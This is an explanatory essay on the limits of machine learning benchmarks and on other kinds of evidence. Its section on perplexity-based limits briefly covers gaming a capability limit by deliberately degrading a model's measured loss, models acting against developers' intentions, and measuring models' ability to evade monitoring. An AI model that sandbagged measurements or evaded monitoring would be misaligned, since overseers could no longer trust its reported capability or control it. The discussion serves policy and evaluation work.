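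Shared tests can also end arguments. Koch and Peterson credit them with settling a long, inconclusive debate over whether speech recognition should use statistics or rules. The 1987 contest was too uneven to decide much, so ImageNet in 2012 is a better example. Neural networks had been out of fashion since the early 2000s, partly because they were hard to train and there was no mathematical guarantee that training would find the best solution. AlexNet won by more than ten points anyway, and research on neural networks took off the following year without anyone having to accept a theory first.

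The evidence that benchmarks let unknown researchers beat famous ones is weaker. In principle anyone can enter, and Koch and Peterson say that in the 1990s and 2000s any method with a winning score was worth considering. But they also report, citing earlier work, that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks the field uses, so outsiders who win usually do so on a test those institutions chose.

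### What reviewers do with a famous name

The usual alternative to a score is the judgement of experts, and several experiments have measured how well that works.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, ran an experiment at WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 submissions had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation, seeing a famous author's name raises that to about 35%, and seeing names from a top company raises it to about 41%.

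Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *Nobel and Novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Reviewers saw only the laureate's name, only the colleague's name, or no name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of those who saw the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the colleague's. The study used a single finance paper, so the effect may not be the same size in machine learning.

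An editor asks for a review to get new evidence about the paper. If the reviewer has already counted the author's reputation and the editor counts it again, the paper gets credit for it twice. This is a problem even though these reviewers were arguably behaving sensibly, since a Nobel laureate's papers probably are better on average.

The best-known experiment of this kind is harder to interpret. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals*, took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious departments, changed the names and institutions to invented ones, and sent the articles back to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. The rejections could be due largely to inconsistent reviewing, though people often cite them as proof of bias towards prestige. These journals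 rejected about 80% of everything they received, so a pure lottery would have rejected about seven of the nine.

Reviewers are inconsistent. In 2021, NeurIPS repeated its 2014 two-committee experiment, again with about a tenth of the submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviewing again. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the real committees disagreed about two fifths less often than random ones would.

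These experiments support the defence up to a point. A scoring program doesn't use the authors' names, and it gives the same result each time. But a bad measure, such as paper length, can also be consistent. None of the experiments shows that scores are better than reviewers at picking out good ideas. Conferences can also deal with the effect of fame by hiding names, which many already do. And benchmark results usually reach the public through the same inconsistent committees, so a score rarely replaces reviewers' judgment.

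### Rankings that survive a new test

Scores can be the steadier guide only if they hold up on new data. Hardt argues that rankings hold up even though accuracy figures don't, and that rankings are therefore the main thing benchmarks offer other researchers.

The most careful evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the study behind the fall of 11 to 14 points on a rebuilt ImageNet test. They took new photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired labellers on the same platform and gave them the same instructions. Here are six of the models they tested on the 10,000 new images:

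| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

With 10,000 images, luck should account for only about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues also doubted that years of tuning against the old images had caused it, because newer models lost less than older ones. A straight line fits the results well:

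new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so for each point gained on the old test, models gained slightly more than a point on the new one. The new images were probably only slightly harder, since Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest images they had collected.

The claim that newer models are more robust depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in error. In percentage points, the better models lost slightly less accuracy. But PNASNet's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, an increase of 63%, while AlexNet's rose by only 29%. The newer models were still far ahead on images nobody had tuned for, so this doesn't mean that tuning had fitted them to the old images.

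Models far apart in the ranking kept their order in the replication, with AlexNet still near the bottom and ResNet-152 still in the middle. The top of the table matters more for judging a state-of-the-art claim, and there the order changed. The state-of-the-art model dropped to third, and the fourth-place model, which had trailed it by 0.4 points, moved to first. Rankings replicate best where the gaps are wide, but a new state of the art usually leads by very little.

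Rankings can also hold under a much bigger change. Hardt reports that the main ImageNet model designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. ImageNot is a dataset of noisy web images, built to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything except size.

Two studies show limits to Hardt's claim. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) plotted accuracy on other image collections against accuracy on ImageNet. The fitted line usually had a slope below 0.05, so a ten-point gain on ImageNet went with less than half a point elsewhere. The exceptions were photographs from wildlife cameras, with a slope of 0.11, and microscope images of proteins, with a slope of 0.29. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen network designs on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures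 of insects, but on pictures of power lines the relationship was reversed. Random designs vary in ways that published ones may not, so this is a harsh test of the claim. Even so, ImageNet rank is a poor guide for choosing a network to inspect power lines.

Hardt doesn't extend the claim to language models, for three reasons. Developers choose their own training data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. People are also running out of ways to test models whose abilities match those of their human graders. Using another model as the judge doesn't help much, because at that level even the best statistical correction for its bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

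The remaining reason is that modern benchmarks combine many tasks, so adding a weak model can change which model wins, as a minor candidate can in an election. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them and loses on two, so A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Now add a weak model C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins but lands between B and A on the other two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem but allows one task with a big gap to decide the winner.

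### Competitions as the strictest test

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, agree that reuse did surprisingly little harm to older benchmarks, but think language models need stricter evaluation. All of them work or have worked at Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

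Sculley and colleagues worry mainly about leakage, which includes contamination and any other way a test's answers can be revealed. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone puts it online or sends it over a network. Even testing a company's model through its own website counts as a leak, because the questions are sent to the company's computers. Organisers must then choose between publishing a test, which lets others reproduce the results but not trust them for long, and keeping it secret, which prevents outsiders from checking the results. Sculley and colleagues would give up the fixed test and repeat the procedure with new questions each time.

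A competition suits this because everyone faces the new questions at once. They describe three designs:

- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before anybody knew. Laboratories published the answers months later.
- In the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for the contest.
- In the Konwinski Prize, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on software faults that people had reported in the meantime.

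Their own stories show how hard it is to prevent leaks. One contest asked for a program to find artificial "alien" signals hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their answers, and the time stamps revealed that order. They had also stored the artificial signals with less numerical precision than the background noise, which left a tiny statistical difference that identified them. Sculley and colleagues count this in favour of competitions, because thousands of rivals will find such a flaw quickly. That seems right, and it is worrying for anyone who relies on a benchmark that only a few people have examined closely.

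A contest on questions that didn't exist when entries closed is about the best way to rule out contamination. It does much less to rule out other causes of a win. A rich team can still enter a bigger system, and luck may matter more than usual. By the same reasoning as for Meta's 27 private variants, if all 1,625 teams in CAFA 5 had been equally good, the best score would have been about 3.4 standard deviations too high on average. A company that keeps its model private would also have to hand it over to run on the organisers' computers. A system finished the next year can't enter the old contest, so comparing it with the winner takes a new contest that includes both.

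### What a single criterion leaves out

Ben Recht, a co-author of the ImageNet replication, also wrote a less flattering commentary on Donoho's essay. Lotfi and colleagues quote him comparing machine learning to an evolutionary search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. Hill climbing means improving in small steps that must each raise the score.

Koch and Peterson tried to measure the narrowing this might cause by estimating how often researchers published on different machine learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly flat. They count that as a decline because the field as a whole was growing exponentially. The monoculture is therefore mostly due to the older methods' shrinking share of research, since people didn't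 abandon them in large numbers.

Their explanation starts with researchers' careers. If a paper needs a winning score, the safest plan is to improve the current winner slightly. After AlexNet showed that bigger networks score higher, companies with the most data and computers could keep winning by building bigger ones. An unnamed scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing guarantees some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

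Benchmarks can't be the whole cause, though, because the field had relied on them for some 25 years before 2012 without narrowing. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at some point in that period. According to Koch and Peterson, limited data and computing kept these methods about equally accurate, and theorists and reviewers also rewarded other qualities, such as simplicity or needing few examples. A benchmark seems to narrow a field when one approach scores much higher than the others and people stop rewarding anything but the score.

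A field may also be right to narrow its research once it finds something that works. Koch and Peterson list drawbacks of this narrowing, including models that nobody can explain and heavy electricity use, but they say it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge overall. They also think its success challenges the belief that science needs free exploration to progress. In 2017, Recht and Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy because it had so little theory behind it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that refusing to use methods that work because nobody can explain them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The same comparison applies equally to a field that pursues only what its benchmarks can score.

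### Ideas that pay off late

Lotfi and colleagues think the field is losing exaptation, a term from biology for when a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become useful for a new purpose. Graphics cards were used for games before they were used to train neural networks, and the core of the method that trains those networks appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Lotfi and colleagues argue that if the whole field selects ideas by benchmark scores, those that score badly now may not survive long enough for a second use to turn up.

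Lotfi and colleagues' clearest case is from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when support vector machines displaced neural networks. Support vector machines separate examples into classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. They looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so researchers moved to them. Lotfi and colleagues call this locally rational but ultimately misleading.

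Benchmarks may not be mainly to blame for the turn away from neural networks. Koch and Peterson say that support vector machines took over because they combined good scores with attractive mathematical guarantees, and that neural networks lost ground largely because they were slow and awkward to train. Such guarantees are the kind of thing that critics of leaderboards want reviewers to value. The scores may also have been accurate for the computers and data of the day, since the graphics cards and large datasets that reversed the ranking arrived only in the late 2000s. The mistake, if there was one, was to treat a ranking of finished systems as a forecast of which idea would succeed later.

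Neural networks had also spent a longer period out of favour before benchmarks took hold. Interest collapsed after the 1969 book *Perceptrons* set out what simple networks could not do, and it revived only in the 1980s. A theoretical argument caused that collapse, at a time when DARPA funded people rather than projects. This is probably the best reply to anyone who thinks experts would have treated unfashionable ideas better.

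Machine translation fits the argument of Lotfi and colleagues somewhat better. Researchers had described a neural approach by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. To look competitive, a new approach had to match years of accumulated tuning, software and data all at once. Such unequal effort can make a sound idea lose for a long time. Neural translation eventually won on the same sort of benchmark that had held it back. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that benchmarks delayed neural translation. The length of the delay is hard to estimate, because it also had to wait for the computers and data that neural networks in general needed.

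Benchmark results eventually vindicated both ideas, which is a good reply to the charge that benchmarks fail to detect merit. But this doesn't show how much the field has lost, because every example anyone can name is an idea that survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that didn't survive. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also point to a study of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the range of topics had stopped widening, though they accept that industry and the cost of computing contributed to this.

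The conservation argument would justify protecting some work from the leaderboard, but it doesn't determine how much. Protected work uses money that could have gone to something with better prospects, and most low-scoring ideas score low because they aren't very good. Lotfi and colleagues suggest protecting such work for a limited time and then checking what it produced, which at least limits the expense.

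Their newest argument is that people still dispute the standards for judging whether an AI system is safe or acts in line with human values, whereas the answer to whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. Decades of experience suggest that higher scores on tests of ordinary abilities go with real progress, but nobody has that experience with safety scores. A field that settles on a safety score too early may get very good at something other than safety.

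### One number for limiting AI

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue about whether a single score could set a shared limit on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure called perplexity. Developers would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits of this kind, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

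Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its education, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score it, researchers give it N tokens of text it hasn't seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

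perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these must be loss values. If they use natural logarithms, as in the formula, the perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the newest models.

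Someone who wants an agreement between companies has good reason to want one number. A company that holds back alone falls behind, so each needs to see that the others are keeping their word. With a long list of tests, every company could emphasise the ones that suited it, as companies already do in their announcements. Lorica (2026) also points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful gauge of progress while models have outgrown many benchmarks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a dataset for scoring every company's models.

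Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for doing them well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall rating of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

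The gap between loss and ability can last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly everything OpenAI's models learned to do in that time came from later training. This is an ordinary construct validity problem, since the loss measures prediction and people want to limit ability.

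Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Making a model look better than it is on a leaderboard usually takes some work, but a company under a limit would want its model to look worse, which takes almost no effort. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. A company could also use a milder trick and have its model set aside 17% of its probability for nonsense tokens. This would raise the loss by about 0.19, roughly the whole published improvement since GPT-3.5, without changing the model's ranking of real words. An auditor would catch something this crude, but the auditor and the company might disagree about whether an unusual choice of training data was a trick or legitimate.

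Comparing models from different companies is difficult even if everyone is honest. Mowshowitz points out that models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data, both of which affect the score. He still thinks the measure is useful, at first mainly for tracking one company's models over time.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them, so progress could jump if the limit ended or somebody broke it.

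They still support the proposal. They think a slowdown that covers only part of the problem buys time, and that the companies could amend a flawed standard more easily than they could agree on a perfect one at the start. Pachocki had also acknowledged several of the problems, including progress outside pretraining, and never proposed using perplexity alone.

Kaplan wants to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure and harder for a rival to check. They also bring back the problem of combining several results into one verdict. A model could be over the limit on one measure and under it on the other three, and the companies would have to agree beforehand whether its developer must then stop.

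## Choosing other evidence to fit the claim

A claim about causes, costs or usefulness usually needs a different kind of study from a benchmark comparison. Choosing one takes three steps:

1. Write the claim down in a sentence that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Ask what people would observe if it were wrong.
3. Pick a method that could produce that observation.

The first step is harder than it sounds. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares machine learning with social psychology and argues that both fields publish many claims that nobody could refute. A paper that reports 91% accuracy on a dataset describes a tool and its performance on that dataset. New data can't contradict this unless the paper also says what wider population the dataset is meant to represent, and papers rarely do. "Our system understands documents better" is no easier to refute, but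 a test on another hundred questions could refute the claim that "our system gets more questions right when the answer combines two passages."

The other two steps follow from the rule for updating odds. To support the claim strongly, a result should be much less likely if the claim is false than if it is true. A rich lab's second win on a similar leaderboard would seldom meet that standard.

| Claim | Suitable method | What would count against it | Main cost |
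|---|---|---|---|
| This part causes the gain | Ablation or another controlled experiment | The score holds up without the part, or with a dummy in its place | Several extra training runs |
| It is better value | Learning curve, or a profile of several measures | The lead disappears at equal cost or with less data | One or more runs per point on a curve; much less for a profile |
| It can do the task however the question is put | Altered test questions | Scores fall after changes that don't trouble people | Writing and checking the questions |
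| It helps people | User study or randomised trial | People without it do just as well | Months of work and participants' pay |
| The result doesn't depend on who got it | Independent replication | Another team finds no gain | Often nearly as much as the original work |
| There is a proof of this theorem | Formal proof checking | The checker rejects the proof, or accepts a proof of something else | Expert reading, and sometimes a very large computer |
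| Its remaining mistakes are mostly of one kind | Qualitative error analysis | Independent readers find mostly other kinds | Days of skilled reading |

### Taking a part out

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, retrain the rest and compare the scores. BBN did something close to this when it cut its dictionary to one pronunciation per word. The idea is simple, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a team adds a memory module to its system and also trains the system for longer. These accuracies are invented:

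| | Ordinary training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 60% | 66% |
| With the module | 63% | 67% |

Adding the module to the old system raises the score by three points, but removing it from the new system lowers the score by only one. Both measurements are correct, because the module helps less once the system has trained for longer. Readers of a paper that shows only the 60% and the 67% may credit the module with all seven points.

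Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone makes no difference, so both look useless in an ablation table. Testing every combination would reveal the redundancy, but ten parts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many training runs for a large model.

Removing a part also makes the system smaller and leaves it with settings the team tuned with the part in place. A better control replaces the part with a dummy of the same size and tunes both versions equally.

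Even a careful ablation shows only that a part of the method matters. To find out why, researchers have to test a prediction that rival explanations don't share.

### A claim about reasoning, worked through

A hypothetical paper adds a "step checker" to a language model, so that the model rereads and corrects each line of its working before going on. On 1,000 mathematics questions, accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, a new state of the art. The paper claims that the checker improves reasoning, with the score as its only evidence.

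"Reasoning" covers too much to test, so a reviewer might ask the authors for a narrower claim, that the checker raises accuracy on problems with many steps because it catches wrong steps. If that were false, the four points would most likely have come from the extra writing, since rereading makes the model produce about twice as much text per question, and models often do better when they write more. Two more versions of the system would test this.

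| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.0% |
| Original model, allowed to write as much as the version with the checker | 77.0% |
| Dummy checker that flags steps at random | 76.8% |
| Real checker | 78.0% |

Three of the four points came from writing more. The remaining point could be luck, since the standard error of the gap is one point if one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions.

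The explanation also predicts where the gain should appear. Long problems have more steps that can go wrong, so the checker should help most there. The last percentage point of the gain is ten questions out of 1,000. Suppose that none of them comes from the 500 problems with one or two steps, three come from the 300 with three to five steps, and seven come from the 200 with six or more. This fits the prediction, but seven questions in 200 is a gain of 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.2. Testing 2,000 new long problems would help much more than running another general benchmark, because a gain of 3.5 points would then be five standard errors.

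A more direct test measures how well the checker detects wrong steps, without using final answers. The researchers take 500 correct solutions, insert a wrong step in half of them, and see which ones the checker flags. If it flags 60% of the solutions with errors and 5% of the others, it does roughly what they say. If it flags 35% and 33%, it can't tell good steps from bad, and their explanation is wrong even if the gain in accuracy is real. This test needs no training and very little computing.

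If both tests go well, the authors can say that the checker catches many wrong steps and that this helps with long mathematics problems. They would need other tests before saying anything about legal or medical reasoning.

### Curves and profiles

A learning curve, which plots the score against the amount of training data, can show a trade-off that a final score hides. Many papers in the 1980s included such curves. Suppose that Method A reaches 70% with 1,000 examples and 90% with 100,000, while Method B reaches 80% and 88%. A leaderboard would rank A first, but a hospital with 1,000 labelled scans should choose B. Curves are unreliable beyond the tested sizes, and drawing one requires training (and ideally tuning) both systems again at every size.

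A profile sets several measures side by side. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding measures to leaderboards such as a model's size, speed, energy and data use, and results for different groups of people.

A single rank can hide how often a model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. One of them consists of factual questions and also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index in November 2026, but it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the top model was Gemini 4 Carbon, which guessed on 11%, while Claude Opus 5.5, close behind it, guessed on 50% (Artificial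 Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a guess rate of 59%, so it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, and 28% of all the answers it gives are wrong. The second has a guess rate of 11%, so it gives 44 wrong answers, which is 7% of its total. Someone who can't check the answers should care about this difference far more than a point or two on the index.

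Artificial Analysis (2026) gives guessing a weight of only 5% in the index. If this part of the score is just the percentage of such questions that a model declines to answer, doubling its weight to 10% and shrinking the other weights in proportion would roughly erase GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about two points over Gemini 4 Carbon. Either weight could be right, depending on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

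Profiles go out of date, and the prices in them go out of date fastest. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists the cost per task as $3.26 for Astra and $1.99 for Argon, but Argon was on a half-price launch offer. At full price it would cost $3.98, more than Astra. A long profile also gives authors more columns in which to come first, so it helps to choose the columns before anyone knows the results.

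### Changing the questions

Hullman and colleagues describe "shortcut learning", in which a model picks up a simple rule that works on the standard test but fails in harder conditions. On some tests that ask questions about pictures, for example, a system can do fairly well by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Testing it without the pictures shows how much of its score depends on seeing them. Removing the passage from a reading test similarly shows whether a system is using the passage to answer the questions.

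Other alterations keep the question intact but change a detail. Some changes, such as renaming the people in a story, should not affect the answer, while others, such as reversing a fact in the passage, should change it. Researchers can give credit only when the system answers both versions correctly, which lowers the score from random guessing, for example from 50% to 25% on yes-or-no questions.

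A changed question may be harder or more ambiguous than the original, so researchers should also test people on both versions. The method also stops working once developers know how the questions are changed, because they can then train for those changes.

### Trials with people

Testing a system alone can't settle whether it helps people. By mid-2025 language models were outscoring experts on several biology benchmarks, which raised the worry that they might help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience.

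The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked on their own for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. Without random assignment, keener or abler people might have chosen the models, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the models from the effect of motivation or ability.

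Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The difference is nowhere near statistically significant.

The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than this suggests, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

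The models look more useful if we count partial progress. The group that used them was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the task with the most successes, compared with 55% of the other group. Most plausibly, the models helped somewhat, but much less than their benchmark scores might have led people to expect.

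One possible reason, based on the participants' chat logs, is that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People who used the models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Benchmark questions are usually written in an expert's vocabulary, and beginners often can't spot a bad answer and ask again as an expert can. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

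Trials also have weaknesses. Participants know which group they're in, and some leave. In this trial, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A small user study, in which researchers watch a dozen people use a system, is far cheaper and often reveals problems nobody predicted, but it can't measure a modest effect. Asking users whether a system helped isn't a safe substitute for a trial. Between the second and eighth weeks of this one, people with the models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

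### Getting someone else to repeat it

*Position Paper: Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls for more neutral comparison studies. In these studies, researchers who know all the methods about equally well and have no new method to promote fix the datasets and tasks in advance. The paper cites a study of methods for predicting survival times, in which varying the datasets, the metric and the way of combining results could give any method, even a simple baseline, almost any rank.

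Replication goes a step further by testing whether a finding holds up when other people look for it. Rerunning the original code on the original data is a weak test, since a contaminated model will get the same inflated score again. Rewriting the program from the paper's description, or collecting new data, can expose more problems. Herrmann and colleagues list several such disappointments, including a review that found machine learning predicted medical outcomes no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

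A failed replication is often ambiguous, because the second team may have been less skilled or changed something that mattered. Hullman and colleagues note that experts don't always agree on what counts as success, and that repeating a result doesn't prove the effect is real, since both studies may share a flaw. Hardly anyone outside the original company can afford to try replicating results from the largest models.

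### Checking a proof by computer

In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a claim almost completely. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so precisely that a small program can verify every step. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's paper, says that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

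The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians who had trusted the experts had therefore accepted a faulty proof of a true theorem.

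A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read announcements of Lean-checked proofs, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post's version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

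The same post reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the theorem was there. The classification's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the ones that matter.

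Readers also need to know whether the check covers the theorem or the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and reports that the two don't correspond. A valid Lean proof still establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't show that the written argument works. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reports milder differences in Anthropic's proof of that theorem. The final statement is the right one, but some of the intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers they come from. None of the differences Asher examined was a mathematical error.

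Making sure that a formal statement matches the intended theorem is much like establishing construct validity, but easier, because mathematicians agree on what the theorem means. A proof checker can't verify the claim "this model reasons better" because nobody has a formal statement of it.

### Reading the mistakes

Qualitative error analysis means reading a system's failures and sorting them into types. Of the methods in the table for finding out what a score means, it takes the least effort. When GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, it gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost three on a separate index for coding. Artificial Analysis traced the loss to a 14-point drop on one test, where the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. A developer can work on that problem, and a user who knows about it can ask for the missing facts.

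The main danger is that readers find what they expect. Someone who believes that a model fails at arithmetic will put ambiguous cases under arithmetic. It helps to have two people sort the same answers separately, without knowing which system wrote them. They should also read some correct answers, because vague sentences in 40% of the wrong answers may look like the cause of the errors even if they are just as common in the correct ones.

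### Putting ideas at the centre

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues for reorganising the field around this sort of evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that researchers are drawn towards chasing benchmark scores without explaining them, or towards proving theorems about networks so simplified that the results may not apply to real ones. Diaz-Rodriguez would have researchers start with an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it.

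One of the paper's examples is mixup, a way of training image classifiers on blends of two pictures, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup is meant to make a network behave more smoothly between its training examples. If it does, the network's output should change in roughly a straight line as a picture of a cat gradually turns into a picture of a dog. Researchers can check this without a leaderboard by plotting the output of a real network.

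The paper's hypothetical case study shows both the appeal of the approach and a weakness. A simplified theory suggests that a language model sticks more firmly to the prompt's topic when the prompt is longer. If so, the similarity between prompt and reply should rise as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens. A flat or falling line would refute the idea. As a negative control, the experiment includes an older type of network that lacks the mechanism in question and so should not show the effect.

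This test is clear and easy to run, but the control isn't good enough. The older network differs from the others in many ways, and probably writes much worse text. Similarity might also rise simply because a longer prompt makes its topic clearer. A better control would measure how similar each prompt is to the text that came next in the document. If that similarity rises just as steeply with prompt length, the pattern has nothing to do with how language models work.

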